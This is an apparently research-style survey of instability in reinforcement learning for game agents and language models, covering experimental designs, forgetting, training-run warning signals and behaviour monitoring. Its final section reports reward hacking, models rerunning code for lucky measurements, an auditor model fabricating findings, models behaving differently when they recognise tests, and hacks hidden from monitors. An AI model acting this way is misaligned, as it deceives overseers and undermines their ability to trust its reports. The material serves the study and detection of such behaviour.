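A game agent and a language model usually differ in network, task, algorithm and starting weights. When one fails and the other does not, any of these differences could be the reason. No published study appears to have varied all four one at a time, but several have done part of this.

### A crossed design

The simplest experiment varies three things: whether the policy starts from pretrained or random weights, whether the task is a game or a language task, and whether training includes a KL penalty towards the starting model. All eight combinations use the same architecture, algorithm and number of updates. If pretraining prevents collapse, pretrained policies should remain stable on both kinds of task. If collapse depends on the task instead, pretrained and randomly initialized policies should collapse on the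 same task.

The three views predict different results for long runs without a penalty.

| Start and task | Pretraining removes most of the danger | The old failures return | Language models fail in ways of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, game | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse from the old causes |
| Random, language | Collapse or no learning | Collapse | Failures tied to tools, routers or text, if the model learns at all |
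| Pretrained, game | Stable | Collapse | At most the old failures |
| Pretrained, language | Stable | Collapse if training is interactive or off-policy | Collapse tied to tools, routers or text |

Under the first view, a penalty should add little. Under the second, it should delay failures caused by drift. Under the third, it might suppress stray control tokens, but it can't correct a gradient computed from the wrong probabilities.

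The penalty also has a different effect on a random start. A network with random weights typically chooses almost evenly among its $K$ actions, and the divergence from an even choice is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln K-H(\pi)$$

For an agent that starts from random weights, penalising divergence from its initial policy amounts to an entropy bonus, which pulls it towards random behaviour. The same penalty pulls a pretrained agent towards useful behaviour. A fairer test would add runs that start from random weights but are penalised for diverging from the pretrained model. This would separate the benefit of inheriting the weights from the benefit of staying near a good policy.

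### Minecraft with and without pretraining

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) provides results for three of the four game cells. Its 248-million-parameter agent learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in online videos. It then trained with RL for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, earning a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

| Start | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
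| Random | No | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
| Pretrained on general videos | Yes | Reward of about 13 |
| Also fine-tuned on early-game videos | Yes | Reward of 25; a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Also fine-tuned on early-game videos | No | Progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes |

The random-start agent had no skill to lose, so its failure to explore was not a collapse and is little evidence about stability. Comparing the last two rows is more useful. Without the penalty, the agent learned to make planks and crafting tables but got no further. The researchers infer from where progress stopped that skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, faded while it practised chopping wood. The run without the penalty also used a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference.

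A second team also found the penalty important in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), even though they used PPO to train only small add-on layers of the same kind of agent. Freezing most of the weights was evidently not enough to protect the agent's behaviour.

*GROOT* (2023) reports that the RL-trained agent lost most abilities unrelated to diamonds despite the penalty. It first looked for trees wherever the researchers placed it. Shenfeld and colleagues found much less forgetting in language models, even without a penalty.

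### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested the forgetting explanation directly. They divided each task into states near the start and states that the agent reaches only later. Early training covers only the states near the start, but interference can damage the agent's behaviour in the later ones.

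The first experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels change with every playthrough. The agent was pretrained to imitate a rule-based program, using 115 billion of its moves, and scored just over 5,000 points. When the researchers fine-tuned it with an asynchronous form of PPO, its score fell and did not recover. Adding a KL penalty for diverging from the pretrained policy, a method called kickstarting, raised the score to over 10,000.

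In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, pretraining covered only Room 7 and later rooms, and fine-tuning then started from the first room. The agent's success rate in Room 7 dropped while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. In a robot-arm task with four stages, the agent had already mastered the last two before fine-tuning, yet ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights.

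Rehearsal helped in all three tasks. It penalises departures from the pretrained policy $\pi_*$ on a stored set of states $B$ from pretraining, whereas kickstarting uses the states that the current policy visits:

$$L_{\text{rehearsal}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*\|\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad L_{\text{kickstart}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_*\|\pi_\theta)\big]$$

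Suppose late states make up 0.1% of the agent's visits and half of the stored set, and the policy has moved by 3 nats in those states. These states add 0.003 to the kickstarting penalty and 1.5 to the rehearsal penalty. Rehearsal therefore protects skills that the agent isn't using yet. With rehearsal, the robot completed all four stages 80% of the time.

Kickstarting worked best for the overall NetHack score, where the pretrained agent already behaved sensibly from the first level. It failed completely on the other two tasks because it kept the agent close to the pretrained policy in early states that pretraining had never covered, which prevented the agent from learning what to do in them.

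These interventions are good evidence that forgetting caused the poor fine-tuning. They also count against the claim that pretraining alone is enough, because a strong prior can be lost. The two remedies worked in NetHack despite some policy lag from asynchronous PPO. The main limit is scale, because Wołczyk and colleagues found forgetting at every network size they tried but did not test models with more than a billion parameters.

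Language models could have the same problem in long tool-use tasks. Their usual KL penalty also averages over contexts that the current policy produces, so it does little to protect a skill needed only after many successful steps. In most mathematics training, however, prompts cover the full range of problems from the start, which may be one reason language models have forgotten less. To test this directly, researchers could teach a model the final steps of a long task, train it by RL on the whole task, and regularly measure its success from saved points near the end.

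### Language models on bandits and tic-tac-toe

Another way to separate the network's effect from the task's is to give a language model a decision problem that researchers have long used to study RL. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits, in which the agent repeatedly presses buttons with unknown average payouts.

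With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried only 40% of the buttons and the two larger ones 65%, even though they could reason before each choice. An agent pressing buttons at random would try 99.5% of them on average. It would earn less than the language models but would not miss good buttons by settling too early. Pretraining therefore gives the model a better starting policy but makes it explore less.

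The smallest model also copied whichever button appeared most often in its history. When the history contained many repetitions, it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues note similar copying in agents trained by imitation and suggest that supervised pretraining causes this behavior.

The largest model avoided most of this copying but did not always act on its reasoning. When asked to use a standard algorithm that balances choosing high-paying buttons against trying rarely used ones, it identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

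RL partly corrected this when the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model for 30,000 updates, using PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty. The share of buttons the model tried fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose, ending 12% higher than before training. Copying fell from 70% to 35% when a button had been repeated no more than ten times, but it remained common after many repetitions. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so the original reward was part of the reason the model tried too few buttons.

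In tic-tac-toe, RL raised the same model's average return against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, its return rose from −0.95 to 0, the value of a draw. The model did well only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

These results fit the view that pretrained models train smoothly, since training stayed stable for 30,000 updates, more than in most of the language-model runs described so far. But the study has no matching runs from random weights or without the KL penalty, so it can't show whether pretraining or the penalty kept training stable.

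Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) come closer to the missing comparison in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, to navigate a text-based grid world. The model chose actions by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each command. A version without pretraining failed when it chose actions the same way.

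This method may itself handicap a random network. If such a network spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, a two-token command is 32,000 times less likely than a one-token command. The agent would almost never try the longer command, and would again fail because it explored too little. A fair comparison would start the random and pretrained networks with similar probabilities over the commands.

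### Language models with little or no pretraining

Training from random weights can succeed. In *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a transformer with about 14,000 parameters from random weights on a sliding puzzle. The model reliably learned the puzzle, which has only 120 positions and three moves.

They compared this run with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and a toy system that used a table of probabilities for moving between states instead of a neural network. In all three, reward rose quickly while answers became shorter, then slowly while answers became longer. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a fast start followed by slow progress is common in optimisation and the curves look different under other starting conditions.

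Hu and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention late in RL, when they briefly switched to supervised training on correct answers. Reward dropped abruptly in both the toy system and the language model, then recovered quickly when RL resumed. The language model was trained on its own correct answers, so unfamiliar data can't easily explain its drop. Since the toy system showed it too, this kind of sudden shift evidently does not require pretraining, or even a neural network.

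Both systems also learned to solve some problems and later forgot how. In the toy system, the researchers traced this to problems that needed different moves from the same state. RL strengthened one move at the expense of the other. The interference between mathematics problems in the language model resembles this, but nobody has traced its cause as directly.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of how the amount of pretraining affects RL. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.001, to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could raise accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%.

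At that stage, however, the result depended on the random seed. In a run that failed, validation reward reached only 10%, all of it for correct formatting, although training reward was nearly identical to that of a successful run. This dependence on the seed had disappeared by 10 billion pretraining tokens. The architecture, task and algorithm stayed the same, so this is good evidence that more pretraining can make RL more reliable. It doesn't show that pretraining prevents collapse late in a run, because the failing seeds never learned the task well.

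The content of pretraining also matters. On harder mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the gain from RL much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters. A crossed experiment should therefore specify both what the model learned in pretraining and how long it trained.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* how a little pretraining can prepare a model for sudden improvement. They trained small transformers to predict whether the product of 50 values, each +1 or −1, is +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples included the full working, and the rest gave only the answer.

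The models learned to be right whenever they wrote out the working and guessed otherwise. If $p$ is the share of answers with working, all of those are right and half of the others are. Keeping only the right answers changes the share to

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}$$

One round of this raises $p$ from 25% to 40%. A model that always picks its most likely token switches from guessing to writing out its full working when $p$ passes about one third. Its accuracy then jumps from 50% to nearly 100%, even though the probabilities have changed gradually. When Tsilivis and colleagues started RL too early in pretraining, the answers became longer but the model sometimes failed to learn the task.

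A model's success rate before RL only partly shows how ready it is for RL. In *Player-1* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 12.67% of Minecraft tests before RL and 16.67% after 100 steps of RL. With supervised training first, the same model started RL only slightly higher, at 17.67%, but reached 51.67%.

A weak base model can also make training unstable under one method and not another. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studied training without an answer key. When the reward came from majority voting, weaker base models were more likely to collapse late in training. A method that blocked the gradient on the final answer stayed stable at every model size tested. An experiment with only one method could therefore give a misleading estimate of how much pretraining matters.

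### One shock applied to several algorithms

The algorithm can make as much difference as the starting weights. In January 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues briefly raised the learning rate partway through training on the half-cheetah robot (*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*). The three algorithms they tested, PPO, SAC and TD3, had performed similarly until then. PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

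SAC and TD3 learn from a store of past experience, which may have helped them recover. After the bad update, the store still contained examples of good behaviour, while PPO had to collect new data with a damaged policy. The experiment did not isolate the effect of this difference. The same spike may also have changed the three policies by different amounts.

The study presents its findings as common to reinforcement learning (RL) and large language models, but its language-model runs trained GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters on next-token prediction, not RL. Its other language-model examples are loss spikes and divergence that developers had reported from pretraining GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. The study therefore provides evidence about RL on games with randomly initialized networks, but none about RL on language models.

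A matching test would apply a learning-rate spike to GRPO runs started from pretrained weights and to runs started from random weights. Researchers would adjust the spike in each run so that the KL divergence between the policies before and after it is the same for both kinds of run. Otherwise, a pretrained model could seem more robust only because the spike barely changed its behaviour.

### The cells that remain empty

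The table combines these results with language-model runs from earlier sections.

| Start and penalty | Game or control task | Language task |
|---|---|---|
| Random, no penalty | Minecraft: almost no learning. Sliding puzzle: reliable learning. Half-cheetah: PPO collapsed after a learning-rate spike | Empty for ordinary text |
| Random, penalty towards a pretrained model | Empty | Empty |
| Pretrained, no penalty | NetHack: collapse. Minecraft: stalled progress | He and colleagues: stable on mathematics. Yuan and colleagues: PPO collapsed in long reasoning |
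| Pretrained, with penalty | NetHack and Minecraft: large gains. Bandits and tic-tac-toe: improvement | Ahmadian and colleagues: stable in short runs. Deng and colleagues: collapse with a very weak penalty |

No row compares games and language under the same conditions. Training from random weights on ordinary text may also give no useful result. If an answer must be one exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, a random policy would find it about once in 33 trillion attempts. The experiment needs tasks with a small vocabulary, such as the sliding puzzle, on which both pretrained and randomly initialized policies can earn some reward from the start.

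All cells should use the same number of updates, the same amount of fresh data per update and the same policy lag, with a matched generator to rule out numerical mismatch. The policies should also start with similar success rates and similar entropy over valid actions, which may require training the random-start policy briefly beforehand. Each cell needs several seeds and the same definition of collapse, and researchers should test skills that the policy is not currently using.

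If pretrained and randomly initialized policies collapsed equally often under these conditions, that would be strong evidence against the view that pretraining removes most of the danger. The NetHack result is already evidence against the stronger claim that pretraining makes a KL penalty unnecessary.

Two results would weaken the case that the instabilities of classic deep reinforcement learning carry over to language models. One is that pretrained models stay stable at the run lengths and levels of policy lag at which game-playing agents failed. The other is that they collapse, but the remedies that work in games, such as limiting changes in the network's features, make no difference.

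If the third view is right, removing control tokens, tools or routers should prevent the failures blamed on them. If collapse remained just as common without them, they would not be the cause. If a game agent with a router and separate programs for acting and learning collapsed in the same way, the failure would be real but not specific to language models.

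## Warning signs in the statistics of a training run

Controlled experiments can show what causes a collapse, but a developer partway through a run has only its logs. Training software records a dozen or so statistics at every step, and several tend to change before the reward falls. But each of these also changes in some healthy runs and stays normal before some failures.

### The standard signals

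The average training reward gives the least warning. It falls only when a collapse is already under way, and it rises during reward hacking. Scores on held-out tasks can reveal reward hacking. *What Broke & Why* describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Held-out tests need many tasks, though. With 32 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points, so a drop from 50% to 40% could easily be due to chance.

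Verma trusts entropy most as a warning sign. In a typical collapse it falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05, starting before the answers visibly get worse. Verma reports that most failed runs showed some warning sign 30 to 100 steps before the reward collapsed, and suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. A fixed threshold doesn't suit every model. The over-trained model in *When RL Fails after SFT* started RL with entropy far below 0.10 but still improved. Entropy can also rise before a collapse, as it did in Deng and colleagues' search agents.

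KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model, and Verma treats values above about 0.5 as a warning. TRL, an open-source training library, logs this divergence in GRPO runs only when they use a KL penalty, according to von Csefalvay's practitioner's guide, *The post-training instrument cluster* (2025). Many current recipes omit the penalty, so their developers would have to add the measurement themselves.

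A falling KL can look like a recovery on a graph even when the model has stopped learning its task. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model made one very large update at step 20, after which its gradients shrank to about 2% of their earlier size. Over the next 50 steps, the penalty pulled the KL term down from 0.74 to 0.055, although the model was no longer learning the task.

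The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio has hit the clipping limit. Von Csefalvay suggests that a value above 30% means the learning rate is too high, and that a value below 1% may mean it is too low. These are rules of thumb, and a low value doesn't mean a run is safe. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the gap between generator and trainer kept growing even though clipping affected very few tokens.

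The same guide recommends checking that the probability ratio stays near 1. The ratio's average over a batch gives almost no information, because its expected value is 1 however far the policy has moved. For example, if the probabilities of two actions change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, and each occurs half the time in samples from the old policy. The average ratio is still 1, but the average squared ratio rises from 1 to 1.64.

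Effective sample size depends on those squares, so in this example the effective share of the batch falls to 61%. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with samples up to ten updates old. The effective share declined first, then the KL divergence between generator and trainer spiked, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) describes the same sequence.

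The effective share doesn't reflect the overall size of the weights, because calculating it involves rescaling them to average 1. If the trainer has moved towards answers that the generator never produces, every sampled answer might have a weight of 0.01, and the effective share would still be 100%. Logging the average weight, which should be close to 1, would catch this.

The gradient norm, or overall size of the gradient, provides less advance warning. In a tool-use run by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, it spiked briefly and the model collapsed soon afterwards. In the search agents, it looked normal while the likelihood of correct answers was already falling. A norm near zero is also a warning sign, because it can mean the answers in each group no longer differ in reward.

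In von Csefalvay's experience, answer length often changes hundreds of training steps before a more obvious failure. Von Csefalvay advises investigating when the average length differs by more than 30% from the starting model's. Many successful reasoning runs would also cross this threshold, since models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer answers as they improved.

Developers can also log the gap between the probabilities that the generator and the trainer compute. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, KL estimates that used only the trainer's probabilities did not show the start of one collapse. But the gap doesn't always give early warning. In a run by Zhang, Li and colleagues, it surged just as accuracy collapsed.

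### Reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt

Entropy measures how much the answers to one prompt vary, but not whether answers differ between prompts. In *RAGEN-2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found agents whose reasoning stayed varied within each prompt but became interchangeable between prompts, which they call template collapse.

Their measure is the mutual information between the prompt $X$, which includes everything that has happened so far, and the reasoning $Z$. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

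$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The last term measures the variety of outputs within a prompt, which ordinary entropy tracks. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the output depends on the prompt. Suppose a model answers two equally common prompts. If it picks evenly between two texts for the first prompt and between two different texts for the second, both terms are 0.69. If it picks evenly between the same two texts for both prompts, the entropy within a prompt is still 0.69 but the mutual information is zero.

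Nobody can compute this exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it from answers already produced in training. With 8 prompts and 16 answers to each, a batch has 128 passages of reasoning. The model scores how likely each passage would have been after each of the 8 prompts. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a passage should usually be most likely after its own prompt. The share of passages for which this is true is called the retrieval accuracy. It falls to chance, which is 12.5% here, when the reasoning has become a template.

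A continuous version compares the passage's likelihood after its own prompt with its average likelihood over all $P$ prompts, counted per token:

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|}\left[\log p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_i)-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_j p(Z_{i,k}\mid X_j)\right]$$

Here $Z_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th of $G$ passages written for prompt $i$.

Wang, Gui and colleagues trained language models, mostly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. Retrieval accuracy fell clearly before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high, but they don't report how many steps earlier it fell. Checking the format of the answers didn't help, because nearly all of them remained correctly formatted. Reasoning got shorter in all eight setups examined, including one with a remedy that largely preserved retrieval accuracy, so shorter reasoning is not a specific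 sign of template collapse.

They then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of data filtering. The best of several versions of the mutual-information measure had a moderate rank correlation with the success rate (+0.39), while the entropy measures had correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. The researchers conclude that entropy points in the wrong direction, but correlations this close to zero suggest that it was uninformative.

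Their explanation is that KL penalties and entropy bonuses push on every prompt in the same way, whereas the reward pushes only where answers to a prompt earn different scores. When rewards barely vary, the uniform push dominates and wears away the differences between prompts. To test this, they trained four models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and let each learn only from prompts with a certain amount of variation in reward.

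| Prompts used for updates | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most variation in reward | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Least variation in reward | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information fell as the variation in reward fell, as the explanation predicts. Entropy was almost as high in the last run as in the first, although the last run succeeded about half as often.

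The mutual-information measure was a less reliable warning sign in another experiment. When the researchers kept every prompt but trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so a developer relying on it would have stopped the better run.

Retrieval accuracy can also be misleading. A model that copied the details of each prompt into the same boilerplate would score high, because the copied details identify the prompt. Some tasks may also call for the same reasoning every time, and a low score on those is harmless.

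### Agents that looked better and solved nothing

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied a different failure, one that can look like progress in ordinary logs. Qwen3 agents attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned a reward of 10 for completing a task, plus a small extra reward for getting better at predicting what they would observe next. In a group where every attempt failed, nearly all the variation in reward came from the predictions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then turned that small variation into full-sized advantages, as it did with the penalties on answer length.

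The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable. Wang replayed 12 episodes from a collapsed agent and 12 from a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent completed no tasks, although it looked better on surface measures: only 0.5% of its moves were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, and its predictions always had the right format. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous one.

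The division by the standard deviation is well established as the cause. When Wang removed it and changed nothing else, a 4-billion-parameter agent finished at 51.6% success instead of 1.0%. An agent without the prediction reward reached 49.5%.

Wang built an alarm from three conditions:

- entropy has declined;
- prediction accuracy has reached 95%;
- episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length.

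The alarm uses the run's history because the three signs tend to appear one after another. Entropy also rises again after a collapse, so its current value can look normal even when the agent no longer solves any tasks.

Wang set the rule's thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to 14 other runs. It raised an alarm before all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and also for one of the 11 runs that looked healthy. That run later scored 38.6% on a larger test, below the 44.1% average for ordinary training, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

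This test is fairer than most tests of warning signs, but it is small. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. Two of the 11 healthy runs had influenced the rule's design, and Wang never scored the runs that finished later, five of which collapsed.

The shortest lead, 13 steps, may also have been too short to use. In the original 4-billion-parameter run, success began to decline about 40 steps before it reached zero, and nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed agent. If other runs declined at a similar pace, the alarm would have come after the decline had begun, and the developer would probably have had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

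The rule also doesn't cover a related failure. Two 8-billion-parameter agents collapsed when Wang trained them on the predictions through a supervised loss instead of the reward. In the agent with detailed measurements, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and replies shrank from 179 tokens to 36, but episodes did not lengthen to the maximum, so the rule's third condition was never met.

The share of groups in which every attempt fails did reach 100% in that run. It also reached 100% in two of the collapses caused by the prediction reward, at about the time success fell to zero. In healthy runs it fell to about 25% as the agents improved. A high share early in training means only that the tasks are still hard, so whether the share is rising or falling matters more than how high it is.

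### Monitors inside attention and routing

Statistics from inside the network could in principle give earlier warning than statistics of its outputs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, built two monitors of this kind and tested them on next-token training of a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, but not on RL.

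The first monitor checks for rounding errors in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. Consistent errors add up faster than random ones. If every update adds a consistent error of 0.01 and a random error of about 1, each has grown to about 100 after 10,000 updates, but after 40,000 the consistent part is 400 and the random part about 200. The monitor therefore measures the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps and checks whether it is becoming concentrated in a few directions.

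Researchers deliberately reduced the precision of the attention calculations. By step 15,000, the spread of recent weight changes over different directions was 51% of that in a healthy run, while the same statistic for the weights themselves was still at 96%. The loss kept falling until about step 19,000, so monitoring the recent changes gave about 4,000 steps of warning.

The second monitor is router entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads a token's probability over the experts. Each monitor responded mainly to its own part of the network, so the two together could help locate a fault. At step 15,000, for example, the attention fault had changed router entropy by less than 0.6%.

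It is unclear how well this monitor would work in RL. Most of the RL runs described so far would have ended before step 15,000. The researchers also recognised the fault by comparing the run with a matching healthy one, which developers seldom have. The routing problem in RL occurs when experts have nearly equal scores, which tend to produce high router entropy, but this monitor is designed to detect low entropy.

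### Lead times and blind spots

The table covers the signals that developers can log during RL. Few of the lead times come from a controlled test.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Lead time | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Collapse | None | Rises during reward hacking |
| Held-out score | Reward hacking | Can fall while training reward still rises | Small tests are noisy |
| Entropy | Narrowing | 30 to 100 steps in Verma's runs | Falls in healthy runs; stays high in template collapse |
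| KL to the reference model | Drift, reward hacking | 30 to 100 steps in Verma's runs | Hides changes on rare prompts; can fall after learning stops |
| Clip fraction | Oversized updates | Not measured | Changes on inputs outside the batch |
| Gradient norm | Unstable updates; no learning signal if near zero | Short | Looked normal early in the search-agent collapse |
| Answer length | Padding or shortening | Hundreds of steps, by von Csefalvay's estimate | Also changes as reasoning improves |
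| Gap between generator and trainer | Numerical mismatch, policy lag | Sometimes none | Flaws in the reward |
| Effective sample size | Unreliable updates from stale samples | Ahead of the KL spike; steps not given | Answers the generator never produces |
| Share of groups that all fail | Missing learning signal | Climbs before success reaches zero | Also high when tasks are hard |
| Mutual information | Template collapse | Ahead of the fall in success; steps not given | Templates that copy details from the prompt |

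Most of these signals are older than language-model RL. Researchers tracked reward, entropy, gradient norm, clip fraction and episode length when training game agents, and effective sample size comes from general statistics. KL to a frozen reference model becomes useful when an agent starts from a pretrained policy, as the Minecraft and NetHack agents did.

Researchers had to invent the other measures because ordinary game agents have nothing comparable to track. The gap between generator and trainer arises only when two programs compute probabilities that should match. Groups of answers that all fail matter because GRPO scores answers against each other, and template collapse requires an agent that writes out its reasoning.

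### False alarms and thresholds chosen afterwards

Low entropy alone would have raised false alarms in three of Wang's runs. One agent's entropy fell to 0.095 while the agent was succeeding, and another's fell to 0.094 without any collapse. A third agent's entropy reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

If collapses are uncommon, most of a fairly accurate alarm's warnings can be false. Suppose 10 of 100 runs collapse, and an alarm catches 90% of collapses but also goes off in 20% of healthy runs. It gives 9 correct warnings and 18 false ones. If a developer waits for three such alarms to agree, and their errors are independent, they get about 7 correct warnings and 1 false one. Real signals are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller, and requiring agreement means missing some collapses.

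Checking several signals together can also help to identify the cause of a problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, who catalogued faults in training on Huawei hardware, warn that similar symptoms can have different causes. In Verma's example, training reward rises while held-out scores fall. If KL is also rising, the model is probably exploiting the reward. If format errors are common in the tests but absent in training, the two probably use different prompt formats. If the model has begun to recite tool outputs, the loss may include tokens that came from the tools.

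Logging many signals makes it easy to find a warning sign after the fact. If each of 12 independent signals has a 10% chance of doing something unusual in any 50 steps, then by chance alone at least one will do so in the 50 steps before 72% of collapses. The only protection is to fix the rule first and test it on other runs, as Wang did. Verma also advises setting thresholds before a run starts, but the suggested values come from one practitioner's experience and have not been tested this way.

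Thresholds relative to a run's own starting values are probably safer than universal ones. Across the open mixture-of-experts models that Huang, Wang and colleagues examined, for example, average router entropy ranged from 49% to 94% of its maximum. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compare the effective share of each batch, $\rho$, with its value $\rho_0$ when the samples are fresh, and use the result to set the learning rate:

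$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\rho/\rho_0}$$

If the effective share drops to a quarter of its normal value, the method halves the learning rate, so a false alarm slows learning for a few steps instead of stopping the run. On a long tool-use task with samples two updates old, the method matched the best accuracy of training on fresh samples in about 42 hours instead of 105. It also changed how advantages are calculated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjusted learning rate.

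## Watching for changes in behaviour during training

Most of the signals above describe token probabilities, gradients or reward, and a model can change its strategy without an unusual change in any of them. OpenAI saw no spike in a training metric while its models were picking up the goblin habit. To notice such a change, developers have to look at what the model does. They can run the same test on saved checkpoints, have another model read samples of the training transcripts, or count how often a particular trait appears.

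### Fixed tests on saved checkpoints

When a test uses the same tasks and grading rules every time, any change in the score beyond sampling noise comes from the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post, describes tests of whether agents bypass explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. The company compares results across generations of models, and a developer could use the same tests to compare checkpoints from a single training run.

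The interval between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change in behaviour. In Wu and Tang's programming runs, hacking took over soon after step 25. Tests every 50 steps would probably have compared the starting model with one that already hacked, so a sudden jump in hacking would have looked the same as a steady rise.

Fixed tests also cover only failures that somebody has thought of, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each would misbehave. A model could get better at spotting tests during a training run, and its score would then change even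 if its behaviour in real use stayed the same.

OpenAI tries to make its comparisons more realistic by having different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. For tasks that need tools, another language model simulates the tool outputs. Inconsistencies in those outputs can still reveal that the situation is artificial.

### Models that read transcripts

Training produces far more text than people can read, so laboratories have language models read it. The models can look for a specific behaviour, such as editing the tests, or summarise what happened, which can reveal unexpected behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts by recursive summarisation. It also describes a case where the model reran the same code in search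 of a lucky measurement. The measurement alone would have looked like an improvement, but the model had written in its own notes what it was doing.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour, and used summaries to follow changes in its strategy. A small model wrote a paragraph about the auditor's strategy in each of 81,000 evaluation transcripts. The researchers clustered these paragraphs into 14 types of strategy and plotted each type's share across training. Their first two reward designs had taught the auditor to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

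Monitors make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) warns that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects may teach the policy hacks that the monitor misses. A falling count of detected hacks could then mean either less hacking or better-hidden hacking. A second monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward would help to distinguish the two. The paper's method keeps what the model learns from detected hacks in a separate set of weights and removes those weights after training. This also prevented some undetected hacks, though the experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

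### How many transcripts are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random transcripts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. But one example is poor evidence that the rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%, because even at the old rate the sample would contain at least one 26% of the time. A developer who wants to detect the rise needs a larger sample and a threshold higher than one example.

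| Transcripts read | Sightings needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
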